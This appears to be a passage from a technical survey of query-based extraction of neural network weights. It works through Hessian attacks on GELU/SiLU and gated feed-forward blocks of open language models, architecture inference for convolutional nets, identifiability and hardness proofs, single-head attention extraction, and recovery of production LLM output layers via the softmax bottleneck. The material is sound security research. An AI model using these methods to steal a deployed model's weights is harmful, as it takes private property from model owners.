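H(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · φ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) · wⱼwⱼᵀ

Each hidden unit contributes one fixed matrix, wⱼwⱼᵀ, multiplied by a number that depends on the input and the chosen output. For a unit with weights (3, 4), the matrix has rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Both rows are multiples of (3, 4), so the matrix is *rank-one*. For a unit with weights (1, −1), the rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

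A single Hessian mixes these pieces and doesn't show how to separate them. But suppose the attacker measures two different mixtures, one the sum of the two matrices above and the other their difference:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 10, 11 | 11, 17 |
| H₂ | 8, 13 | 13, 15 |

The attacker looks for a number t that makes H₁ + tH₂ a rank-one matrix. A rank-one two-by-two matrix has a determinant of zero, and here the determinant is 49(1 − t²), so t must be 1 or −1. With t = 1, the rows are (18, 24) and (24, 32), both multiples of (3, 4). With t = −1, they are (2, −2) and (−2, 2), both multiples of (1, −1). The attacker has now recovered both units' directions from the two Hessians, but not their signs, because w and −w give the same matrix.

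Hasan and Vassilev's targets had 64 inputs and 128 hidden units, too many for this simple algebra. Their attack instead starts from random guesses for all 128 directions and adjusts them, together with the mixing numbers, to match the measured Hessians as closely as possible. It repeats this from several starting points and keeps the best fit.

### What the measurements cost

Estimating a Hessian by second differences takes one query at the chosen point, two more for each of the d inputs, and four for each pair of inputs. The total is

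1 + 2d + 4 · d(d − 1)/2 = 2d² + 1

which is 8,193 queries for d = 64. Doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the cost. Each answer contains all 64 outputs, however, so the same queries give a Hessian for every output. The attacker can then combine these in different proportions without further queries.

Hasan and Vassilev trained small, four-block vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared the recovered directions with the true ones. Alignment is the average absolute cosine of the angle between the recovered and true directions, where 1 is perfect. The next table shows how alignment depended on the number of Hessians, for one target with each activation.

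| Hessians used | Alignment, GELU | Alignment, SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Four Hessians cannot be enough, because they supply only 8,320 independent numbers for 8,576 unknowns. The fitting procedure still reproduced them closely while getting the directions entirely wrong, so a good fit does not prove that the attack has worked. Eight Hessians supply enough equations, but small measurement errors still cause large errors in the directions.

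With 16 Hessians, the average alignment over three independently trained targets per activation was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU, or angles of about 23 and 20 degrees. This is much less precise than the 20 or more bits that attacks on ReLU networks reach in the first layer. Better measurements would help only a little. On one GELU target, replacing the measured Hessians with exact ones raised the alignment from 0.920 to 0.934.

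The team then kept the recovered directions fixed and fitted the remaining parameters to 12,000 further inputs and outputs of the same feed-forward network. They replaced that network in the original classifier with this copy, and the classifier chose the same class as before on 92.8% of test pictures for GELU and 95.0% for SiLU. Only this one component was replaced, so these figures don't measure the extraction of a whole model. Hasan and Vassilev also point out that such agreement doesn't show that the recovered directions are right.

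Rounding the outputs to four decimal places disrupted the attack when the step size h was small, but a larger step largely restored it. With h = 0.01, the alignment fell to 0.33, and random noise of about the same size had the same effect. Rounding can shift each output by 0.00005, so a second difference can be off by 0.0002. Dividing by h² gives an error of up to 2 in the second derivative. With h = 0.3, the error is at most about 0.002, and the alignment recovered to 0.919 under rounding and 0.908 under noise. Each new step size the attacker tries requires another 8,193 queries. Larger steps had also helped Noman and colleagues' attacker against rounding in ReLU networks.

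The main limitation is that the attacker in these experiments sends arbitrary vectors directly into the feed-forward network and reads its output. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that such access could arise where a service runs parts of a model separately. Someone using the whole classifier can submit only pictures and see only the final layer's output.

### Gated blocks in real language models

Many current language models use a more complicated feed-forward network, in which each hidden unit applies a smooth activation to one number, the gate g, and multiplies the result by a second number, the value u. With SiLU as the activation, the unit outputs SiLU(g) · u. This design is called SwiGLU, or GeGLU when the activation is GELU. Asselineau and colleagues' attack does not cover such products.

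Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered these blocks by querying each input x together with its opposite, −x. The blocks have no biases, so reversing the input reverses both g and u. Suppose g = 2 and u = 3 at x. The unit produces 5.285 at x and 0.715 at −x. Half the sum of the two answers is 3, and half the difference is 2.285. Now suppose the gate's weights had the opposite sign, so that g = −2:

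| | Answer at x | Answer at −x | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2, u = 3 | 5.285 | 0.715 | 3 | 2.285 |
| g = −2, u = 3 | −0.715 | −5.285 | −3 | 2.285 |

The half-difference is the same in both cases, so the attacker can find the sizes of the weights from it before knowing the gate's sign. The half-sum then gives the sign. For a block with thousands of units, the attacker first obtains candidate gate directions from Hessians, as in the previous attack. The attacker then finds the other weights by a numerical fit to the half-differences, and all the signs by solving a system of linear equations based on the half-sums.

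The fit has to separate the length of a gate's weight vector from the strength of the value it multiplies. The half-difference grows with the square of the gate's length for small inputs, and in proportion to the length for large inputs. By comparing the two regimes, the attacker can work out how much of the response comes from the gate's length and how much from the value's strength.

Shi and Fu tested the attack on blocks from open-weight language models by Alibaba, Meta and Google, running them in 64-bit arithmetic.

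| Source of the block | Hidden units | Part recovered | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 3,072 each | All 1,024 inputs, 128 of 1,024 outputs | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 8,192 | 256 of 2,048 inputs, 128 outputs | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | 6,912 | All 1,152 inputs and outputs | 5 × 10⁻³ |

These are trained weights from working language models, and the layers are far wider than any in the ReLU experiments. Measuring complete Hessians for all 1,024 inputs of a Qwen block would have required about 268 million queries. Shi and Fu therefore started with 192 inputs and added the rest in stages, measuring the curvature only along selected directions. The attack used between 9.9 million and 28.5 million queries per block, depending on how much of the block it covered. At 10 to 100 milliseconds per query, the attack would take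 between 27 hours and 33 days.

Lower precision made the results much worse. In four experiments using arithmetic formats that models commonly run in, the median error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no run reproduced every stored weight. The 4.6% error came from a Qwen block running in a 16-bit format, where only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched the stored ones exactly. The attack recovered most of the block's gate directions almost perfectly, but the worst had a cosine of 0.05 with the true direction, so the attack had missed it.

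These experiments also query the block directly. Shi and Fu state that nobody has shown how to obtain a block's responses from the final outputs of a complete model, where attention layers and other blocks stand in between. Their results make it unlikely that the gated block itself protects a language model's weights, but they do not make the block easier to reach.

### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a *kernel*, at many positions in an image. Each position acts as a neuron that is connected only to the pixels under the kernel. Take a row of four pixels and a kernel with weights 3 and 1. The layer computes

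r₁ = 3x₁ + x₂, r₂ = 3x₂ + x₃, r₃ = 3x₃ + x₄

Written as an ordinary neuron, r₂ has the weights (0, 3, 1, 0). A convolutional layer is therefore a fully connected layer with many zeros and repeated weights. Canales-Martínez, Shamir and colleagues stated that the existing attack should work on such layers unchanged.

A layer with 32 kernels of 5 by 5 weights, applied to a 28-by-28 image, has 18,432 neurons. Neurons that share a kernel have the same weights, so an attacker needs to recover the weights of only one neuron per kernel.

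Pooling, which usually follows, shrinks the image by combining neighbouring responses. Average pooling is linear and adds no kinks. Max pooling keeps only the largest response in each window, so the output also bends where two responses tie for the maximum. If r₁ and r₂ share a window, the attacker who measures second differences at such a tie recovers the difference between their weights:

(3, 1, 0, 0) − (0, 3, 1, 0) = (3, −2, −1, 0)

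An attacker who mistook this for a neuron's weights would get the layer wrong. If the attacker recognises it as a tie, it is just as informative as an ordinary critical point. For a kernel with weights a and b, the difference has the form (a, b − a, −b, 0), so the ratio a : b must be 3 : 1. Max pooling also hides some ordinary critical points, because a ReLU that switches affects the output only if its response is the largest in the window.

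In 2024, *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* used a side-channel attack on a microcontroller to extract networks that are not fully connected, which it described as still out of reach for purely cryptanalytic attacks. The side channel provided information about the computation beyond the answers to queries. Later attacks needed only queries, and Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) list several in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. In the raw-output setting, attackers have extracted networks with max pooling, and then deeper ones in the style of VGG, a well-known family of image classifiers. In the hard-label setting, Sun and colleagues handled average pooling, and Chen and colleagues later sped up the extraction of networks with max pooling.

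### Finding the width and depth of a network

All these attacks on convolutional networks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Nearly all the attacks on fully connected networks assumed this too, although Rolnick and Körding had shown in theory that the bends in the boundaries reveal the architecture. Knowing a layer's width helps the attacker reject false neurons. For example, if the layer has 20 neurons, the attacker can keep the 20 largest groups of matching critical points and discard the rest.

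Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, found that guessing too many neurons for a layer leaves zeros at the end of the next layer's recovered weights. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the attacker guesses five. The attacker keeps the five largest groups, of which the last two are false. Neurons in the next layer take no input from these two, so each one's recovered weights look like (2, −1, 3, 0, 0). The number of zeros at the end equals the number of extra neurons in the guess. A correct or low guess leaves no such zeros, so the attack starts with a guess of one neuron and raises it one at a time.

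One method of finding signs also helps test a guessed width. It compares the network's output at a chosen input with its outputs at two others. Exactly one of the two matches if the guessed width is correct, and neither matches if it is too low.

The attacker also has to know when to stop looking for more layers. They can recognize the last hidden layer because each of its neurons has the same effect on the output at every critical point, whereas an earlier neuron's effect varies. Shen and colleagues ran the complete attack on a range of ReLU networks, including some whose layers get wider, and recovered both the architecture and the weights.

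### Reading a convolutional layer from its zeros

Besides a convolutional layer's width, its designer chooses the kernel's size, the *stride* (how far the kernel moves between positions), the *padding* (whether a border of zeros surrounds the image) and the type of pooling. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can determine these four from the recovered weights, mainly from where the zeros lie.

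| Property | Trace in the recovered weights |
|---|---|
| Layer type | A fully connected neuron has weights for the whole image; a convolutional one has them only in a small box |
| Kernel size | The size of the box |
| Stride | The distances between boxes are multiples of it |
| Padding | Boxes at the edge of the image are cut short |
| Max pooling | Some weight vectors are differences between two positions of the kernel |
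| Average pooling | Each weight is spread evenly over a block the size of the pooling window |

Suppose the attacker finds two neurons whose non-zero weights each fill a box of 5 by 5 pixels, one starting at row 4, column 6, and the other at row 10, column 8. The kernel is then 5 by 5. The boxes are offset by 6 rows and 2 columns, and the stride must divide both numbers, so it is 1 or 2. Finding more boxes would show which. If a box at the top edge is only three rows high, its other two rows must lie outside the image, so the layer uses padding.

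The attacker first has to set aside points from deeper layers, where a neuron depends on several overlapping boxes and so usually on a larger area. A max-pooling tie also covers two boxes. If the boxes are offset diagonally, their combined outline can fit inside a square, but it leaves some of the square's corners empty, so the attacker can tell the tie apart from a single large kernel.

These clues take little extra work to obtain, because the attacker has already recovered the vectors to find the weights. A few points per layer are enough, however many weights the kernel has. The clues are the same whether the attacker sees logits or only labels, since both attacks recover the same vectors. Liu and colleagues report that they exactly identified the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few additional queries.

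The method still assumes convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with ReLU activations throughout, 64-bit arithmetic and an attacker who can submit any real-valued input. By contrast, the attacks on transformer blocks handle smooth activations, but they assume the attacker knows the block's dimensions and activation function in advance and can query the block in isolation.

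## Proofs about which networks queries can and cannot identify

A theorem can cover every network of a certain kind, whereas an experiment shows only that an attack worked on the networks tested. But a theorem depends on its assumptions, and most of the theorems below assume that the oracle's answers are exact. The theorems also separate two questions that experiments tend to mix, whether a network is identifiable and whether an attacker can find it efficiently. An efficient algorithm runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, such as the square or the cube.

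### Exact recovery with one or two hidden layers

The oldest of these results concern *threshold units*, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is high enough and 0 otherwise. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Learning Neural Nets* (Baum, 1990) describes a query algorithm that quickly learns networks with one hidden layer of four threshold units. Without queries, fitting a network of these units to a given set of examples is NP-hard, as *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (Baum and Lang, 1990) points out. With queries, the attacker can take two inputs that get different labels, find a hidden unit whose boundary passes between them, and repeat with other pairs. The proof covers only networks with up to four hidden units, but in Baum and Lang's tests the method also learned randomly generated networks with 200.

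According to *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026), Fefferman and Markel investigated in 1993 whether oracle access is enough to reconstruct a feedforward network. Milli and colleagues' proof for ReLU networks with one hidden layer requires linearly independent weight vectors, so it covers only networks with no more neurons than inputs.

Daniely and Granot (2021) removed that limit in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*. Their algorithm recovers a network with one hidden layer of any width, provided that its weights are in *general position*. This condition rules out certain coincidences, such as an activation boundary that runs parallel to a coordinate axis, or two stretches of an axis that share the same linear function. Adding a random number between −2⁻ᵈ and 2⁻ᵈ to every weight, where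 d is the number of inputs, removes these coincidences with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵈ.

Like the practical attacks on small networks, the algorithm finds critical points and measures the change in slope at each, but it doesn't have to find the neurons' signs. A neuron and its reversed version differ only by a linear function, so adding a single linear function to the copy corrects the errors from all the wrong signs. Subtracting the recovered neurons from the target leaves only this linear function, which d + 1 queries determine. The total number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of first-layer weights.

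For two hidden layers (three layers of weights, as counted in the paper's title), Daniely and Granot need two more assumptions. The first hidden layer must have no more neurons than the network has inputs, and any small change in a single first-layer output must change the final output. Together with general position, these conditions let the attacker vary one first-layer neuron without changing the others and see an effect whenever that neuron is on. The second condition holds for most networks whose second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. Under these assumptions, the algorithm recovers the whole network in polynomial time.

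The guarantee applies to exact real numbers. With 100 inputs, the random changes that put a network in general position can be as small as 10⁻³⁰, while neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. A polynomial query count therefore doesn't mean the attack would work with rounded numbers, and rounding did limit the experiments on deeper networks.

### Networks that hide a bump

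Without general position, exact recovery can take any number of queries. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, illustrate this with a network of one input and three neurons. With numbers filled in, it is

F(x) = ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(x − 3.01) − ReLU(2x − 6.01)

The output is zero everywhere except between 3 and 3.01, where it rises to 0.005 and falls back to zero. An attacker searching from −10 to 10 measures a slope of zero at both ends and in the middle, so bisection doesn't help locate the bump. About 2,000 evenly spaced queries would find it, but a bump a million times narrower would require about two billion.

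Chen and colleagues therefore settle for an approximate copy. They draw the inputs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and require the average squared difference between the copy and the target to be at most ε. A copy that misses the bump above has an average squared error below 10⁻⁷, so it usually meets this requirement. Their algorithm produces such a copy for every ReLU network with one hidden layer, in time polynomial in the numbers of inputs and neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and 1/ε. The size of the weights matters because large weights could turn a narrow bump into a tall spike, and missing that spike could push the average error above ε.

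The algorithm divides a random line into equal intervals and compares the slopes at their midpoints. Each difference gives a candidate neuron. Several neurons may switch within one interval, but Chen and colleagues proved that this happens only when the neurons are nearly alike, and that a much smaller network can approximate such a cluster. Linear regression then combines the candidates into a copy of the target network. The method does not recover the target's individual weights, but it works on networks with many more neurons than they need, where Milli's condition fails.

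### Networks that contain a cipher

No efficient algorithm can do the same for all deeper networks, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* by building networks that compute a *pseudorandom function*, which is quick to compute with a short secret key. Without the key, nobody can tell the function's outputs from coin flips in a reasonable time, even after seeing its outputs on many inputs of their choice.

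A ReLU network can compute such a function because it can implement a logic circuit. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the logical AND. The logical NOT is 1 − x₁. These two gates are enough to build any logic circuit, and the key can be stored in the network's weights.

If the pseudorandom function is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn every network of this depth from queries. Such an algorithm, run on the network with the key inside, would produce a copy that predicts the answers to new inputs. Nobody can predict coin flips better than chance, so these predictions would distinguish the answers from coin flips and break the pseudorandom function.

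This argument has a gap, because the function takes only zeros and ones, while an attacker can send a network any real numbers. An input of 0.5 might reveal something about the circuit that zeros and ones would not. Chen and colleagues close the gap with a construction by Daniely and Vardi, which first converts each positive input to 1 and each negative input to 0. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the conversion must produce intermediate values near zero. The network therefore also computes a penalty for each input, equal to 1 where the conversion is incomplete and falling to 0 a little further out. It subtracts the penalties from the function's output and applies a final ReLU.

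Suppose the function equals 1 on the bits (1, 0), the conversion is incomplete within 0.01 of zero, and the penalty is zero at 0.02.

| Query | Bits | Total penalty | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, −0.4) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.015, −0.4) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.005, −0.4) | conversion incomplete | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who knows the function's value for (1, 0) can work out all three outputs without access to the network. A real-valued query therefore gives the attacker nothing that a query with bits would not, and the security of the function carries over to the network.

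How deep the network must be depends on which cryptographic problem the proof relies on and on what the attacker can do.

| Hidden layers | What the attacker gets | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Outputs for random inputs | Learning with Rounding |
| 6 | Outputs for chosen inputs | Decisional Diffie–Hellman |
| Some fixed number | Outputs for chosen inputs | Learning with Errors |

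The paper's title result, for two hidden layers, does not cover extraction by query. It relies on a function that multiplies the input by a secret list of whole numbers, keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, and rounds it. The secret is believed to be hard to find from random inputs, but an attacker who chooses the inputs can set all but one entry to zero and work out the secret numbers one at a time. Chen and colleagues also have a result for attackers who see only random examples, and it needs no cryptographic assumption. It rules out efficient algorithms that use only averages over the data, as almost all known methods with proofs do.

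The other two rows do apply to extraction. The paper calls the attacker's questions "label queries", but each answer is the network's full numerical output. The theorem shows that, in the worst case, copying the network's behaviour is hard, as well as recovering its weights. It counts any program as a copy if its average squared error on Gaussian inputs is at most 1/16.

In 2022, it was only partly known whether queries can identify networks with more than one but fewer than six hidden layers. Daniely and Granot's algorithm works on many, but not all, networks with two hidden layers. The known pseudorandom functions based on widely believed assumptions needed circuits at least four layers deep, and converting real numbers into bits adds two more layers, for a total of six. Chen and colleagues note that a full answer seems closely tied to how shallow such a circuit can be, an old open question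 in the theory of computation.

### Why trained networks can still be easy

The hardness theorem does not conflict with the successful attacks on trained networks. It rules out an algorithm that works for every network of a given depth as the networks grow, but it allows one that works for nearly every network anyone trains and fails on those that contain a cipher. Liu and colleagues' complete extractions of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each are also consistent with the theorem, because it does not apply to networks of one fixed size.

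There is also reason to expect trained networks to be easier to identify from queries than the worst case. Training learns a function from examples in a reasonable time, which no method can do for a pseudorandom function. Ordinary training on a pseudorandom function's outputs would therefore not find it, and someone would have to write the key into the network's weights by hand. This argument is weaker for inputs unlike the training data, where a network's behaviour may be complicated in ways that training never tested.

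For the same reason, the theorem is not evidence that any particular deployed model is secure. It shows that some large networks resist every efficient attack, so researchers' failure to find better attacks cannot be the only reason extraction gets harder with size. Whether large trained networks are among those that resist is an empirical question.

### One attention head in d + d² queries

Transformers pose a different problem because their attention layers apply a softmax to numbers the attacker never sees. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave what they believe is the first proof that queries can recover the parameters of softmax attention. Their proof for a single attention head is short.

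The head receives a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_N, each of length d. It compares every vector with the last one, giving vector i the score

sᵢ = xᵢᵀ W x_N

where W is a d-by-d matrix. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights αᵢ that sum to one, and the output is a weighted average:

f = Σᵢ αᵢ · (xᵢ·v)

The unknowns are the matrix W and the vector v, called the value vector. (In a real transformer W is the product of two smaller matrices, the key and query projections. They affect the output only through W, so an attacker can't separate them.)

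If the input sequence is a single vector x, the softmax must give it weight 1, so the output is x·v. Querying eᵢ, the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, returns the i-th entry of v, so d queries recover all of v.

With two vectors, softmax reduces to the formula for logistic regression. The attacker sends u + eⱼ followed by eⱼ, where u is a vector of the attacker's choice. The difference between the scores is

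(u + eⱼ)ᵀ W eⱼ − eⱼᵀ W eⱼ = uᵀ W eⱼ

so the log-odds of the first weight, α, equal uᵀWeⱼ. The output is

y = vⱼ + α · (u·v)

The attacker knows everything here except α, so they solve for α and take its log-odds, as in Tramèr and colleagues' attack on logistic regression. If u is eᵢ, the result is the entry of W in row i and column j.

Suppose d = 2, the secret value vector is v = (2, 1), and the secret matrix W has rows (1, −2) and (0.5, 3). The queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), sent alone, return 2 and 1, which are the entries of v. Four queries with two vectors give W:

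| Sequence | Output | α | Log-odds | Entry of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (1, 0) | 3.4621 | (3.4621 − 2) / 2 = 0.7311 | 1.00 | row 1, column 1 |
| (1, 1), (1, 0) | 2.6225 | (2.6225 − 2) / 1 = 0.6225 | 0.50 | row 2, column 1 |
| (1, 1), (0, 1) | 1.2384 | (1.2384 − 1) / 2 = 0.1192 | −2.00 | row 1, column 2 |
| (0, 2), (0, 1) | 1.9526 | (1.9526 − 1) / 1 = 0.9526 | 3.00 | row 2, column 2 |

The attack takes d queries for v and d² for W, or six here. If some entry of v is zero, computing α would require dividing by zero, so the attacker adds a second coordinate to u and subtracts its contribution afterwards. If all of v is zero, the output is always zero and W can't be recovered.

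The same method extends to a transformer with one attention head followed by a ReLU feed-forward network without biases. Single-vector queries bypass the attention, so the attacker can extract the feed-forward network separately. The attacker then sends each longer sequence X together with its negative, −X. Negating every vector leaves the attention scores unchanged, because each score multiplies two of them, but it negates the weighted average. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the second answer from the first removes the ReLUs and leaves the output of a plain attention head. The attacker still needs a method for extracting the feed-forward network. The method of Milli and colleagues works if the weight vectors are linearly independent. Daniely and Granot's method doesn't apply directly to networks without biases, though Bhattamishra and colleagues conjecture that it could be adapted.

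### Fewer queries and noisy answers

In large models, W has far fewer free parameters than entries. At a typical width of 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. But if the key and query projections have 128 rows each, they contain only about a million numbers in total, and W has a *rank* of at most 128, meaning that all its columns are combinations of the same 128 vectors.

Bhattamishra and colleagues use this to reduce the number of queries from order d² to order rd, where r is the rank. The attacker draws two random vectors, a and b, and sends a + b followed by b. The log-odds are then aᵀWb, a single number that depends on every entry of W. After enough of these measurements, the attacker looks for the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit them all. The nuclear norm is a measure of size, and minimising it favours matrices of low rank. With high probability, the resulting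 matrix is exactly W. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give the number of queries for a particular model.

Exact answers matter because when α is near 0 or 1, a small error in α changes the log-odds a lot. Rounding can then destroy the log-odds, as it does for extreme softmax probabilities. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by making the query vectors smaller, so that the log-odds stay between −0.5 and 0.5. In that range, converting α to log-odds multiplies an error by at most 5.

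With this change, d + d² queries recover W and v to any chosen accuracy, even if every answer is off by up to some tolerance. The attacker needs to know a bound M on the overall size of W, and the non-zero entries of v must not be smaller than some μ. The proof then allows an error of about

μ · ε / (80 · M² · d)

in each answer, where ε is the acceptable total error in W. For d = 4,096, M = 10, μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The tolerance shrinks only polynomially as the model grows, so the theorem holds, but an API that rounds to five decimal places is far outside it. An attacker may manage with less precision than the proof requires, since 80 and the other factors cover the worst case.

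The attacker can still recover the parameters when the oracle returns only whether the output is positive, as long as no entry of v is too close to zero. The attacker rescales the two vectors so that the log-odds stay fixed and uses bisection to find where the answer flips. Like other label attacks, this recovers only the direction of v, not its length.

### Several heads at once

Real transformers use several heads in each attention layer and add up their contributions. With two heads, the step that made the single-head attack easy no longer works, because a single-vector query returns only x·(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the two value vectors, and the attacker can't tell how the sum divides between the heads. A two-vector query returns an output that combines two unknown weights, one from each head. If u·v₁ and u·v₂ are both 1 and the weights together contribute 1.0 to the output, the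 weights might be 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.1.

More queries would rule out many of these combinations, but sometimes no number of queries is enough. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove this with heads that share the same matrix W. Both heads then give every vector the same weight, and only the sum of their value vectors affects the output. Using the matrix from the example above, all of these have the same output for every sequence:

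| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Second model | (0.5, 0.25) | (1.5, 0.75) |
| Third model | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

The third model is just the single head from the example, so an attacker can't even tell how many heads are in use.

The proposition rules out any algorithm that recovers the parameters of every multi-head layer. It is weaker evidence about trained models, because the construction needs heads with identical matrices. Similarly, ReLU networks with dead neurons are not identifiable, but attackers still recover the rest of their weights. The proposition leaves open whether most multi-head layers, whose heads differ, are identifiable.

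Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the layer is identifiable up to the order of its heads if the heads occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces. For example, one head might use only the first two entries of each vector and the other only the last two. Sequences whose vectors have zeros in the last two entries would make the second head output zero, so the attacker could extract the first with the single-head method. In general, the attacker would also have to find the subspaces. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest using second derivatives but haven't proved that this works, partly because queries give only approximate derivatives. Ordinary training also doesn't force heads into orthogonal subspaces.

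The ambiguity doesn't prevent an attacker from copying the model's behaviour, because all three models in the table compute the same function and any of them would work. Finding one is the harder problem. Bhattamishra and colleagues leave open whether queries are enough to learn a close approximation to a multi-head layer when its parameters can't be recovered. They add that it isn't clear whether any algorithm could always decide if two known sets of multi-head parameters compute the same function.

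## What production language models have revealed: the final layer

Researchers have recovered only the last layer's weights from commercial language models by querying them. That layer is linear and has far more outputs than inputs, which leaves a measurable pattern in the model's answers.

### The softmax bottleneck

Given a prompt, a language model computes an internal vector, g(prompt), whose length h is the model's *hidden dimension*. It multiplies this vector by the *output projection matrix* W to get one logit per token, and then applies softmax:

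p = softmax(W · g(prompt))

W has one row for each token and h columns. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. Every logit vector is a combination of W's h columns, so the logit vectors for every prompt lie in a space of at most h dimensions, just as the points on a flat sheet of paper lie in a two-dimensional plane within a three-dimensional room.

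This restriction is known as the *softmax bottleneck*, although it comes from W and not from the softmax. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) credits Yang and colleagues with formalising it in 2017. Researchers were at first interested in it mainly as a limit on the probabilities a model can express.

### Six prompts to a four-token model

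Take a model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Suppose its matrix W has the rows (3, 1), (1, 3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and six prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 2). The attacker knows none of these numbers and sees only the logits:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
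| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | −1 |
| B | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| D | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Every column is a combination of the first two. For example, the fifth is 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The attacker can detect this with singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and gives each one a size, called its *singular value*. The singular values here are 11.3, 8, 0 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the hidden dimension is 2.

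The first two columns also give the attacker a version of W:

| Token | True row of W | Recovered row |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| B | (1, 3) | (4, −2) |
| C | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
| D | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) |

The recovered matrix is WM, where M is the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The columns of M are the hidden vectors of the first two prompts, which the attacker doesn't know. More prompts would not reveal M, because replacing W by WM and every hidden vector g by M⁻¹g leaves all the logits unchanged. This ambiguity is larger than the one from reordering and rescaling ReLU neurons. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, M has about 16.8 million entries.

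The recovered matrix still lets the attacker calculate some logits without querying for them. If a new prompt gives tokens A and B logits of 5 and 3, its column must be the first column plus half the second, so the logits for C and D are 1 and −1.

### Removing softmax's constant

An attacker who sees log-probabilities instead of logits also has to remove the constant that softmax hides. This constant changes from prompt to prompt, so leaving it in would add a direction and give the table for the six prompts three nonzero singular values.

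Once the attacker subtracts each column's average, the singular values are 8, 8, 0 and 0, so the hidden dimension is again 2. The attacker recovers W with its average row, (1, 1), subtracted from every row, still multiplied by an unknown matrix. Subtracting the average row does not change the probabilities.

### An earlier attack with known hidden vectors

The unknown matrix M disappears if the attacker can compute the hidden vectors. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021), Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues studied text classifiers that consist of a public language model, such as Google's BERT, followed by a private linear layer. They called the setting grey-box because the attacker can see part of the model.

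If the owner has left the public part unchanged, the attacker can run it on any text to get the hidden vector, and then query the classifier on the same text. As in the attack on logistic regression, each answer gives linear equations in the private weights. Zanella-Béguelin's team needed as many queries as the hidden dimension for a sentiment classifier, and twice as many for a three-class classifier. The copies agreed with their targets on every test input. Ordinary sentences worked as queries, so the attack would be hard to distinguish from normal use.

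The attack worked less well when the owner had also retrained the public part, because the attacker's hidden vectors were then only approximate. On the sentiment task, agreement was about ten percentage points lower than for a copy trained on the target's answers, though the attack used 1,821 queries instead of 67,349. It performed poorly on the three-class task. A hybrid attack, which trained a copy of the public part and then solved for the last layer, improved agreement by up to four points over training alone.

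### Tests on open models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues had no access to the hidden vectors, so they accepted that the matrix M would remain unknown. They first tested their attack on open models, where they could check the answers. Because rounding errors turn the zero singular values into small nonzero ones, the researchers looked for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values.

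| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The large error for GPT-2 Small revealed that the model's hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions at the precision the team first used. At 64-bit precision, all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest.

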